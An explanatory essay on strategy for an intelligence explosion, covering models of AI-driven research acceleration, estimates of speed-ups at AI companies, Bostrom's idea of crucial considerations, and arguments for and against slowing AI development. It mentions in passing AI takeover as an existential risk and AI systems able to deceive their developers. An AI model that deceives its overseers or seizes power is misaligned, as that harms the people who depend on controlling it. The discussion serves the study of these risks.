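# Crucial considerations and strategic uncertainty in planning for an intelligence explosion

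## The intelligence explosion and why strategy for it is uncertain

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that AI capabilities, and then technology in general, advance far faster than before. The mathematician I. J. Good used the phrase in 1965, when he argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Many writers now use the term "recursive self-improvement". The idea remained a thought experiment for decades, but by late 2026 AI companies were publishing measurements of how much their models contributed to building the next ones.

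Even with better forecasts, it would be hard to know how to make an intelligence explosion go well. People who agree about what is coming still disagree about whether slowing AI development would help or harm, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can tell which actions have better consequences over the very long run.

### How AI research could speed itself up

An AI company can improve its models by spending more computing power on training or by finding better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same computing power. Human researchers used to find all of these algorithms themselves. Once models can write code, run experiments and suggest ideas, they can help find better algorithms, which are then used to build better models that can help find the next ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this the core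 feedback loop and work out how strong it has to be to cause an intelligence explosion.

They write *A* for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of capability), *C* for capabilities, and *Ȧ* for the rate at which algorithmic improvements arrive. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, ε: the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1%. If the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay constant, progress speeds up by itself when

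$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. In traditional industries it is well below one, because ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The second term is the feedback through AI, which is the effect of better algorithms on capabilities multiplied by the effect of better capabilities on the rate of discovery. Suppose the first term is 0.4. If the second is 0.5, the total is 0.9, so a 10% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by about 9%, and growth gradually slows. If the second is 0.7, the total is 1.1, so the same improvement raises the rate of discovery by about 11%, and growth accelerates.

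So AI can speed up research a good deal without setting off an explosion. The elasticities can also change, and the loop weakens if research becomes limited by something AI does not supply, such as chips for experiments, good data or the judgement to pick a worthwhile question. Cunningham and colleagues call the condition above "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Writing on strategy mostly uses "intelligence explosion" more loosely, which is reasonable because an acceleration that later hits a ceiling could still transform the world.

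### Where matters stood in late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated what their condition requires. They put the return to research effort at about one, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, that capabilities respond to algorithmic efficiency with an elasticity of about 6.5. With these figures, the loop sustains itself if one extra index point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

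To estimate the actual return, they used a report by engineers at the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude made them four times as productive. Over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8, a fourfold gain works out at 9% per point, a little over half of what the condition requires. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But they also think the return per point has been rising, which an average over the whole period would not show.

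The companies' own figures suggest rapid change. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI, which said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), in which Favaro and Clark report that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Favaro and Clark also compared the decisions Claude and human researchers made in AI research. The Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did better 64% of the time. The first two figures measure AI use and code output, which need not rise at the same rate as discoveries.

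An outside check followed in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the estimate's weaknesses: it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models, and rests largely on tasks with clear answers. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current speed-up. Readers cannot check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment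 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sceptics cited in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* complain of a lack of rigour, or attribute the gains to spending on computing power, which is growing even faster. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the acceleration, which partly answers the second complaint.

A doubled pace is consistent with the finding that the loop was too weak to sustain itself, because a laboratory can work twice as fast with AI help and still need ever more chips and people to keep accelerating. The September estimate may soon be out of date. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. By Cunningham and colleagues'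 calculation, a doubling exceeds the 15% threshold if the newer model scores less than five index points above the older one. Informal staff polls are far too unreliable to settle the matter, and individual productivity is only one input to research, but a calculation that starts from early 2025 would miss such a recent jump.

Anthropic's own threshold for dramatic acceleration requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI be the plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). METR had already gone further in its *Review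 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which said that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future.

### A century in a decade

Faster AI research matters to the rest of the world because the systems doing it could do other research too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a hundred years of technological progress in under ten.

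Their argument compares two growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by about 4% a year. AI research effort, which they measure by the number of human researchers who would contribute as much, was on course in early 2025 to grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given quality was falling tenfold and the stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold. While AI contributes little, its growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI effort equals human effort, the total starts to grow at roughly the AI rate.

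Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as a field matures and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse model both effects and find that total research effort must rise at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Effort that grows by 4% a year multiplies about 50-fold in a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes ten times as many researchers, so effort must rise about 500-fold before allowing for duplication. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, other trends slow and no self-sustaining loop appears in AI software (they give such a loop roughly even odds). AI research effort still grows about fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade, far more than the required 600-fold.

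More thinking may not speed up research proportionally, because drug trials take years and laboratories need equipment and manual work. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could still advance quickly on their own, and that abundant thinking would be used to design far better experiments and analyse existing data. They then raise the required increase in thinking tenfold, to about 10,000-fold, and still expect the available increase to be well above that. The tenfold allowance is a judgement. If thinking can substitute for experiments even moderately well, the surplus is so large that the exact allowance hardly matters. If it mostly cannot, even a further million-fold increase in thinking would add little, and the speed of experiments would limit progress. They claim only that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not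 if nobody agrees to slow down.

### What people want from the outcome, and what they do not know

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such a decade to bring developments including AI takeover, seizures of power by small groups, new weapons, and digital beings that may deserve moral concern. Most writing on how to prepare relies on a few ideas from ethics and decision theory.

*Expected value* is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A programme that costs 20 units and has a one-in-ten chance of preventing a loss of 1,000 has an expected value of 100 − 20 = 80, even though nine times in ten it achieves nothing. *Impartial altruism* is the aim of doing good with equal concern for everyone, wherever or whenever they live. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a takeover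 by AI systems. *Lock-in* is a state in which some feature of society becomes very hard to change for a very long time. For instance, a government staffed by AI could copy its founding values unchanged for centuries, whereas a dictator's human supporters may waver.

People alive now would suffer from an AI takeover, so one can fear it without being an impartial altruist. Impartial altruists also count the interests of all later generations, which is why lock-in is so prominent in this literature. Decisions made over a few years could fix the conditions of life for an enormous number of people.

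Someone who accepts all of these ideas can still be uncertain about both facts and values. They may not know whether the feedback loop in AI research will become strong enough to sustain itself, which is a factual uncertainty that measurement can reduce. They may also be unsure whether a digital mind's suffering counts as much as a person's. That is a question of values that can't be settled with a benchmark, although the answer could determine which future is worth aiming for.

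Strategic uncertainty is uncertainty about which actions would help, and it can remain when everything else is settled. Someone who has decided that a slower intelligence explosion would be better, because institutions would have longer to react, may still not know whether to oppose faster work on algorithms today. MacAskill and Moorhouse list bringing the explosion's start *forward* among the ways of slowing it. Faster algorithmic progress now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, so the fastest period might be gentler. Suppose that a gentler peak has a value of +10 and that merely bringing the danger closer has a value of −10. If the first result has a probability of 55% and the second 45%, the expected value of speeding up is +1. If the probabilities are swapped, it is −1, and the same person should oppose the faster work.

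Strategy is also uncertain because there may be relevant arguments that nobody has thought of yet. Some of them may be crucial considerations, which would overturn a plan rather than adjust it. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone in 1925 trying to prepare for the next hundred years of ideas, and judge that even with great effort this person could not have come close to foreseeing many of the main developments. They expect an intelligence explosion to bring conceptual advances of similar size in fields the plans depend on, such as ethics and decision theory.

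### Why trial and error helps little

People usually cope with strategic uncertainty by trying something, watching what happens and adjusting. That works when they get many attempts, learn the result of each before the next, and can undo their mistakes.

Faster technological change gives institutions fewer attempts to get policy right. A legislature that passes a law, watches it for four years and then amends it gets 25 rounds in a century. If a century's worth of technology arrives in ten years and the legislature keeps its old pace, it gets two or three. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to technology advancing as it did from 1925 to 2025 while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At a tenfold speed-up, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to settle his response to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother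 Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If each model arrives sooner than the last, people also have less time to verify that it is safe before it helps build its successor, as Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Amodei's November proposals are meant to restore some of that time. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary by Tech Trenches, Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one, and it wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. The commentary objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the company's own delay. Even if everyone kept to such waits, they would allow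 time to test a model, but not to find out how a new law or treaty works in practice.

Some of the largest decisions also come only once. Nobody can learn from earlier intelligence explosions which rules for dividing the resources of space work well, or how much power to hand to AI systems. The first decisions may persist. The last major international agreement on outer space has gone almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it indefinitely. A group that used AI to seize a government would also control the more capable AI that came afterwards, so its opponents could not use that AI to restore the balance of power.

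## What makes a consideration crucial

People who cannot learn from repeated attempts have to rely largely on argument to choose a plan, so a single new argument can overturn the whole plan. In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) calls such an argument a crucial consideration.

Bostrom illustrates the idea with a hiker who uses a map and compass to fine-tune a route, and works out how much water to pour away to travel lighter without running out. The hiker then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing anywhere and all the earlier effort to read it more precisely is now worthless.

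The discovery does not tell the hiker where to go. If the needle is equally likely to point in any direction, following it brings the hiker no closer to the destination on average, and neither does walking the opposite way. The hiker needs another guide. Other crucial considerations do recommend the opposite direction. Bostrom allowed for both possibilities in the 2007 article that introduced the term, where he wrote that our efforts so far might prove "orthogonal or worse" to the right direction, as quoted in EA Forum's *Crucial consideration*. (Orthogonal means at right angles, so that the effort achieves nothing either way.)

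### Bostrom's definitions

In the talk, Bostrom informally defines a crucial consideration as an idea or argument that might reveal the need for "a major change of direction or priority" rather than a minor course adjustment. He defines it more exactly as one that radically changes the expected value of pursuing a high-level subgoal (a broad intermediate aim).

The exact definition assumes a fixed standard for judging outcomes. Bostrom mostly uses utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about the greatest total well-being, counting everyone equally. Nobody can calculate how each action affects total well-being over the whole future, so people pursue subgoals such as "slow AI development" or "increase international cooperation." Bostrom compares this to how chess programs work. A program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it looks perhaps a dozen half-moves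 ahead and scores the resulting positions by rough signs of advantage, such as how many pieces remain and how safe the king is. A crucial consideration can show that pursuing a subgoal makes outcomes worse by the chosen standard, much as someone might discover that a chess program has been awarding points for something that loses games.

Bostrom keeps the informal definition because an argument might undermine utilitarianism itself. Someone who stopped being a utilitarian might have to change direction even though no subgoal's expected value had changed by utilitarian standards.

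Chapter 15 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014) has another version. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 29* describes the chapter's version of a crucial consideration as an idea that could change our views substantially, for example by reversing the sign of the desirability of important interventions. The sign is whether more of something is good or bad on balance. An intervention is narrower than a subgoal because it is a particular action, such as campaigning for a law. For example, a campaign to slow AI development might provoke a backlash that speeds it up. Someone who discovered this should drop the campaign but could still believe that slower development would be better.

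### Reversing a sign and reversing a ranking

These definitions can disagree, as an invented example shows. Let delaying AI be worth +10 if people use the extra time to prepare, and −15 if the delay hands the lead to a careless developer. If *p* is the probability of the good result, the expected value of delay is

$$10p - 15(1-p) = 25p - 15$$

which is zero at *p* = 0.6.

An advocate of delay starts with *p* = 0.8, which makes delay worth +5. New evidence about the careless developer then lowers *p* to 0.4, which makes delay worth −5. Because the sign has reversed, the advocate should stop campaigning, even with no other use for the time and money, and should hope that other campaigners for delay fail.

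If the evidence lowers *p* only to 0.7, delay is worth +2.5, which is still better than doing nothing. But if the same people and money could go to a rival plan worth 3, advocates should switch to it once *p* drops below 0.72. The evidence has then reversed the ranking of the two plans without changing the sign of delay's value, so an advocate who switches can still wish the remaining campaigners well. An advocate who fails to notice the drop to 0.7 loses only 0.5, while one who fails to notice a drop to 0.4 loses 8, because the campaign does 5 units of harm and the rival plan's 3 units are lost as well.

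A plan's expected value can change sign without changing much, and it can change a lot without affecting which plan is best. If delay is the only plan on offer, a fall in *p* from 0.61 to 0.59 turns its expected value from positive to negative, but the value drops by only half a unit, which is hardly a radical change. A fall from 1 to 0.75 cuts the value of delay from 10 to 3.75, yet delay still beats the rival plan. Read literally, Bostrom's exact definition makes the evidence behind the larger fall the better candidate for a crucial consideration, although it should not change anyone's decision. It is more useful for planners to ask whether the best choice changes and how much they would lose by missing the change, which is closer to the informal definition.

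Two pieces of information can together change a choice that neither would change alone. Bostrom uses the term *crucial consideration component* for an argument, idea or piece of data that is not crucial by itself but has a substantial probability of playing a central part in a crucial consideration. For example, the advocate of delay might learn that the careless developer is only months behind, which is not very worrying if the developer would respect a delay, or that the developer would ignore a delay, which is not very worrying if it is years behind. Suppose either discovery alone lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.75, so that delay is worth 3.75 and remains the best plan, but both together lower *p* to 0.4, which makes delay harmful.

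The slides for Bostrom's *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* list insects among the areas where crucial considerations or components may remain. Insects are enormously numerous, and if they can also suffer, a policy's effect on them might outweigh its effect on humans. Bostrom claims only that the question is open. The number of insects is no reason to change a policy if they feel nothing, and proof that a single insect can suffer would matter much less if insects were rare. An organisation that discarded each finding because it changed nothing at the time would never combine them.

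### The nanotechnology ladder

A *deliberation ladder* is a series of crucial considerations that point in alternating directions about one subgoal. Bostrom's example from technology policy is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the molecular scale. Some of the reasoning comes from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

1. Fund it. Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy supply. Only the benefits count so far.
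2. Do not fund it. States or terrorists could use it to make new weapons of mass destruction, which would pose an existential risk. This adds the harms.
3. Fund it. If the technology is possible, someone will almost certainly develop it sooner or later, and if responsible people hold back, irresponsible people will do it. The alternative to funding is now a world in which someone else builds nanotechnology, where before it was a world without any.
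4. Do not add funding. Responsible developers are already ahead, so more money would only bring the technology sooner and leave less time to prepare. What matters here is the effect of *extra* money, given what others already spend.
5. Launch a huge project at once. Hardly anyone is preparing for the dangers, and nobody will do so seriously until a massive project is under way. An earlier project starts from less advanced technology and so takes longer, which leaves more years for preparation. The new element is an account of what makes people prepare.
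6. Oppose extra funding. Superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) or ubiquitous surveillance might arrive first and reduce the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the dangers from them. This brings in the order in which technologies arrive.
7. Do not oppose it. Opposition would antagonise nanotechnology researchers and make other scientists regard the opponents as anti-science. A small group can hardly change national funding anyway, and could achieve more by working with the researchers on safeguards. The last addition is the political cost of acting on the previous conclusion.

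The least intuitive step is the call to launch a project at once. Suppose a project launched today would take 30 years to deliver nanotechnology, while one launched in 15 years, with better tools, would take 20. The early project would finish in year 30 and the late one in year 35, so starting early brings the danger five years closer. But the argument assumes that people prepare seriously only once a project is under way, which gives them 30 years to prepare with the early project and only 20 with the late one. If they would start preparing today regardless, the late project would allow 35 years and the early one 30, and waiting would be better.

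The same reasoning could apply to any dangerous technology. *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (Haggstrom, 2014) reproduces the general version from Bostrom's book, which moves from the premise that the risks of a technology X are great to the conclusion that a serious effort to develop X should begin immediately.

The argument about order also rests on arithmetic. Suppose superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that superintelligence, if it comes first and goes well, removes the risk from nanotechnology. With superintelligence first, the total risk is 10%. With nanotechnology first, humanity faces both risks, for a total of 10% plus 10% of the remaining 90%, or 19%. This comparison holds only if humanity will have to face superintelligence eventually. Bostrom bases that assumption on his technological completion conjecture, which says that unless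 civilisation collapses, people will eventually develop all the important capabilities that technology can provide. If people could permanently refrain from building superintelligence, they would face only the 10% risk from nanotechnology, and building superintelligence first would be no safer.

The advice not to oppose funding for nanotechnology concerns only whether opposing it would backfire. It reverses an intervention without changing the subgoal of slowing nanotechnology, because it gives no reason to think that faster nanotechnology is good.

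Bostrom sees no clear reason to think that the ladder ends there, and he finds it disconcerting that the practical conclusion keeps switching as one thinks further. But he gives the steps no magnitudes, and whether the conclusion really switches depends on them. Later considerations do not cancel earlier ones, since the medical benefits are as real at the end of the ladder as at the start. For the conclusion to switch every time, each new consideration has to outweigh the balance of everything before it, and someone who accepts the newest argument because it is the newest does not check whether it does. Four invented considerations worth +2, −5, +7 and −6 produce running totals of +2, −3, +4 and −2, so the conclusion switches at every step after the first. If the third were worth only +1, the total would stay negative from the second consideration on.

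Further thinking can also lead people back to their original choice for a different reason. In an example on the EA Forum, an altruist becomes vegan out of concern for animals in factory farms, then accepts that eating animal products is permissible because it increases the number of animals that get to live. Later the altruist decides that farm animals' lives contain more suffering than good, and returns to the vegan diet to avoid adding to that suffering. The diet now depends on a belief about the quality of farm animals' lives, which evidence of much better farms could change.

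### Why ordinary goals seldom produce ladders

Bostrom thinks that ladders are especially likely for people who follow utilitarianism wherever it leads, and much less likely for someone who wants a healthy family, a successful career and some relaxation. Billions of people have pursued these goals and learned from the results. Evolution may also have shaped our desires to fit the opportunities we can exploit. But most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in the far future and in advanced civilisations nobody has observed.

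He illustrates the contrast with a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list so that colleagues no longer have to enter every address by hand. By ordinary standards, this is a small improvement with no downside. But it also helps the department work faster, which may contribute to AI. If AI is arriving too soon for people to prepare, this contribution could be the mailing list's main effect, and the secretary may have made the world slightly worse in expectation.

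The utilitarian goal can also be hard to understand, unlike a parent's goal of having a healthy child. If the universe is infinite and already contains infinite well-being, one more happy life does not increase the total, and it is unclear how a utilitarian should compare any two actions.

Bostrom also suggests that we may live fairly near a turning point in history, such as the arrival of superintelligence. We are near enough to see some of what will shape the future, but not near enough for the right course of action to be obvious. Utilitarians give such a moment enormous weight because so many later lives depend on it. Most people give it less weight, since they don't consider raising a thousand children a thousand times as valuable as raising one.

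His last suggestion is that people have only recently found some of the concepts for thinking about these questions, and are still making discoveries with them. If this were the main cause, reversals should become rarer as people exhaust the new ideas, though our lack of experience with the far future will be harder to overcome.

These explanations also apply to people who are not impartial altruists. Bostrom notes in his slides that some versions of egoism are also hard to grasp, and an egoist who hopes to live for a billion years must plan for a world as unfamiliar as the utilitarian's. An intelligence explosion would make ordinary plans less secure too. Advice on which career will support a family is based on generations in which occupations changed fairly slowly, so it may be a poor guide if a century of technological progress happens in a decade.

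### Crucial relative to what?

The same fact can be crucial to one person and irrelevant to another. Evidence that insects suffer could overturn a utilitarian's priorities but not those of someone who cares only about humans. In the delay example, evidence that puts *p* at 0.4 reverses the plan of someone who started at 0.8, but not that of someone who started at 0.3 and already opposed delay. Whether a fact is crucial also depends on the available alternatives, since a fall to 0.7 changes priorities only because a rival plan is worth 3.

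The order in which people discover considerations can determine which of them are crucial. If they find the four invented considerations in the order +2, +7, −5, −6, the running totals are +2, +9, +4 and −2. The −5 and the +7 no longer flip the verdict, and only the −6 does. The final total is −2 in either order. Similarly, the argument that irresponsible people would develop nanotechnology anyway reverses the verdict only for someone already worried about weapons. To someone who had thought only of the benefits, it would be one more reason to provide funding.

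Whether a consideration is crucial depends on someone's goal and on their plan, beliefs and options at the time. Once these are fixed, whether a new fact changes the best choice is not a matter of taste. But the number of times a plan has been reversed partly reflects the order in which people happened to think of things, so a plan that has been reversed many times is not necessarily a closer call than one that has been reversed only a few times.

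### Recognising one in advance

When people have already thought of a question, a rough calculation can show whether it is potentially crucial before they work out how the answer affects the plan. The advocate of delay knows that the plan becomes harmful when *p* falls below 0.6, and can ask which findings could push it that low. Finding out how the careless developer would respond to a delay could do so, but finding out whether the delay would last 50 weeks or 52 probably could not. The developer's response is therefore worth investigating as a potentially crucial question, even though the answer may leave the plan unchanged.

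This method cannot find arguments that nobody has thought of. Drexler's argument links the start of a project to when people begin to take its dangers seriously. Before anyone made that link, a planner comparing early and late projects would have had no reason to list "what makes people start preparing?" as an open question. Components are hard to identify for a similar reason. Bostrom describes the typical reaction to one as "This looks really intriguing, this could be important", but many unimportant ideas provoke the same reaction.

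A commenter on *Superintelligence 29* infers that a crucial consideration must contradict an answer we already feel certain about, and that we should therefore seek other opinions on the matters where we are most confident. This is only partly right, because weakly held beliefs need checking too. Someone who puts *p* at 0.61 barely favours delay, so a little evidence is enough to reverse the plan. The commenter then asks how anyone can look for such ideas without having to consider crackpot theories.

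### The risk of overrating clever arguments

Calling an argument a possible crucial consideration gives it importance before anyone has established that it is sound. Scott Alexander points out in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, an argument's persuasiveness is no evidence that it is true, and one should keep one's earlier belief. For instance, a planner might think there is a 10% chance that speeding up some technology would be safer, and then hear a persuasive case for it. If someone could have produced an equally persuasive case 90% of the time whether or not the conclusion was true, the probability stays at 10%. If someone could have done so 90% of the time when the conclusion was true but 30% of the time when it was false, the probability rises substantially, to 25%, but the conclusion is still probably false.

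Long chains of reasoning are especially fragile. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), an essay by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives the example of the economist Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson lists ten conditions and gives each a probability of 50–80%. The product of these probabilities is between 0.1% and 11%, and it is completely off if he has greatly overestimated even one of them or left out a condition. Drexler's argument, as Haggstrom reproduces it, has five premises. If each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 33%.

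GiveWell therefore prefers to make final decisions by what it calls cluster thinking, which means looking at a choice from several perspectives and limiting the influence of any that is very uncertain. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as promising as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. GiveWell supports this partly by noting that successful forecasting systems combine several models. But combining models does not by itself limit the influence of extreme claims. If someone maximising expected value gives a 1% probability to a model on which the stakes are a million units, that model still adds 10,000 units to the calculation. The limit is a separate rule and needs its own defence. GiveWell defends it by comparison with a drunk person, who would be wise to distrust any argument for jumping from a height, however large the promised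 benefit.

GiveWell at first resisted several ideas, including some about global catastrophic risks, because they seemed to rest on naive chains of logic, but it later came to regard them as extremely important. It concludes that such reasoning is valuable for generating and examining ideas, and that the world needs more of it. Bostrom thinks that a new argument should usually change one's estimates by less than first seems warranted.

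A long chain of considerations also makes it easy to stop at a conclusion one likes. In Bostrom's joking example, a voter decides that reasoning through six steps about whether to vote proves exceptional judgement, and is therefore a reason to vote. The mathematician Haggstrom faced a more serious case, having worked on projects aimed at general AI while believing that slower progress would usually be safer. He saw that Drexler's argument could justify his work, but relied instead on the hope that he would increase the share of AI researchers who care about controlling AI, and admitted that he might be deluding himself.

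Caution about new arguments is easiest to justify when the existing plan has a good record. A vaccination programme can have such a record, which gives a donor reason to keep funding it when someone presents an ingenious case for something else. Plans to slow down or speed up an intelligence explosion have no record, and their supporters adopted them because of arguments as long and untested as the new ones. A planner who discounts a new argument for being long and untested therefore has to discount the case for the current plan too.

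## Arguments that reverse AI strategy

There are serious arguments for and against slower AI development as a subgoal, and in 2026 it became a legislative issue. In September the head of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down, and by the end of November he had outlined a law. Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* covers many of the arguments on each side. Each argument depends on a premise that a reasonable person could reject, and rejecting it often reverses the conclusion.

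### What extra time would buy

The simplest case for slowing down is that people need time to work on *alignment*, getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI seemed to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but he considers today's models a "gold mine" for such research.

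His two positions are consistent only if the value of extra time depends on which AI systems researchers have to study. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) builds this assumption into a model. Before AGI exists (AI with roughly human abilities across the board, though Bostrom doesn't define the term), researchers can study only its precursors, and safety improves at a moderate rate. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety research. Safety then improves very fast for weeks or months and fast for about another year, before the tractable problems run out.

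Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%, and a year of research lowers it by a tenth if researchers have only precursors but by half if they have the real system. A year's delay now would reduce the risk to 18%, while a year's delay once the system exists would reduce it to 10%. If the world will tolerate only one year of delay, using it now wastes most of its value. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to speed up the approach to AGI so that research on the real system can begin sooner. Someone who cares only about time for safety research could therefore oppose a slowdown today and demand one later.

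The conclusion depends on how closely today's models resemble the dangerous ones. If they are similar enough for the lessons to carry over, the productive stage has already begun and Bostrom's advice is nearly the same as Amodei's. If superintelligence will work quite differently, a delay now would come too early. Bostrom adds that if people see an early pause achieve nothing, they may refuse a later one that would have helped.

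### Chips, brains and the order of arrival

Bostrom argues in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* that we probably should not celebrate faster computer hardware. More computing power lets developers use brute force where they would otherwise need insight, so they can build powerful AI sooner and with less understanding of how it works. By this argument, anyone who wants AI progress to slow down should also want hardware progress to slow down.

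The case for pausing AI development weakens if chips keep improving during the pause. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the stock of chips for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, developers would have about six times as much computing power after a two-year pause as before it, and perhaps better algorithms. Capabilities could then jump, and society would have no chance to adapt to the models in between. Bostrom lists this "overhang" among the ways a pause could make the transition more dangerous. The argument fails if the pause also covers chips and algorithms.

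According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei prefers a law that blocks the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than one that caps computing power. An overhang could still build up while a developer waited below a threshold, but a developer that improved its safety could proceed sooner than under a fixed moratorium.

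Slowing AI also gives other technologies time to arrive first. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, suggest using the time to create a team of genetically engineered geniuses who could help humanity through the transition. Another candidate is whole brain emulation, a working computer copy of a human brain. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists the beliefs that favour promoting it, including pessimism that people can work out how to control AI and little worry about "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates parts of the brain. Someone who expects emulation research to produce neuromorphic AI first should oppose that research, even if emulations would be safe.

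Developing emulation first also means going through two dangerous transitions. Suppose emulation carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and AI carries 20%. Going straight to AI then gives an 80% chance of survival. Emulation first does better only if it lowers the later risk from AI below about 16%, because 95% of 84% is roughly 80%. If emulated researchers could reduce the risk that much, it would be worth slowing AI so that they arrive first.

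### Races and the size of a lead

A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful one overtake it. Suppose the leader could launch superintelligence today with a 20% risk of catastrophe or in six months with a 10% risk, while a careless rival would launch as soon as it could, with a 40% risk. If the leader is more than six months ahead, waiting halves the risk. If it is less than six months ahead, the rival launches first and the risk doubles. A leader unsure of its position should wait only if the probability of a large enough lead exceeds two-thirds, since

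$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 10\% + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 40\% = 20\%$$

Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a frontrunner to use up its own lead in this way. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But in early 2026 he thought it was unclear who was ahead, and he put the lead at a few months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's similar view that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, and that they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months.

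Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would use up about half of a three-month lead. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would also apply to American rivals, so it would not change the order among American companies, but 90 days is half of a six-month lead over China. The actual loss may be smaller, because a company could keep using its older models for research during the wait. Losses could also accumulate if the law required a wait for every new generation and Chinese developers did not slow down.

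If the rival slows down too, the leader can wait without losing its place. Bostrom suggests that two closely matched countries might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. He also expects trouble with such agreements, since one side may cheat or accuse the other of cheating, and the campaign for a pause may itself convince governments that AI is a strategic prize. The argument from races therefore counts against some slowdowns and in favour of others, depending on whether anyone can verify that rivals comply.

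### Dangers that waiting leaves in place

Superintelligence might help prevent wars and counter engineered diseases, so a world that postpones it stays exposed to those dangers for longer. Bostrom distinguishes *state risks*, such as war between nuclear powers, which continue for as long as the world remains in a certain condition, from step risks, which people face once, when they make a change. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the second kind *transition risks*, and launching superintelligence is one of them. Delaying the launch can lower the transition risk, but it adds years of state risk.

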